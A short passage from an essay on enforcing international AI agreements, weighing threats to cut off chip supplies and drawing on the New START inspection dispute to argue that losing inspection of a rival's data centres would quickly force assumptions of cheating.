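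Supporters of tough penalties add that a credible threat may never have to be carried out, as with the American sanctions laws of the 1970s. This is a good argument for threatening to cut off chips to countries that trail in AI, but a much weaker one for threatening the countries that lead.

Recent experience with New START suggests how equally powerful countries enforce a treaty. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States declared Russia in breach and later revoked Russian inspectors' visas, according to Wasil and colleagues, but both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads and delivery systems. Each could wait because a few hidden warheads would not have changed the balance between two very large arsenals. In AI, a government that could no longer inspect its rival's data centres would have much less time before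 it had to assume its rival was cheating.
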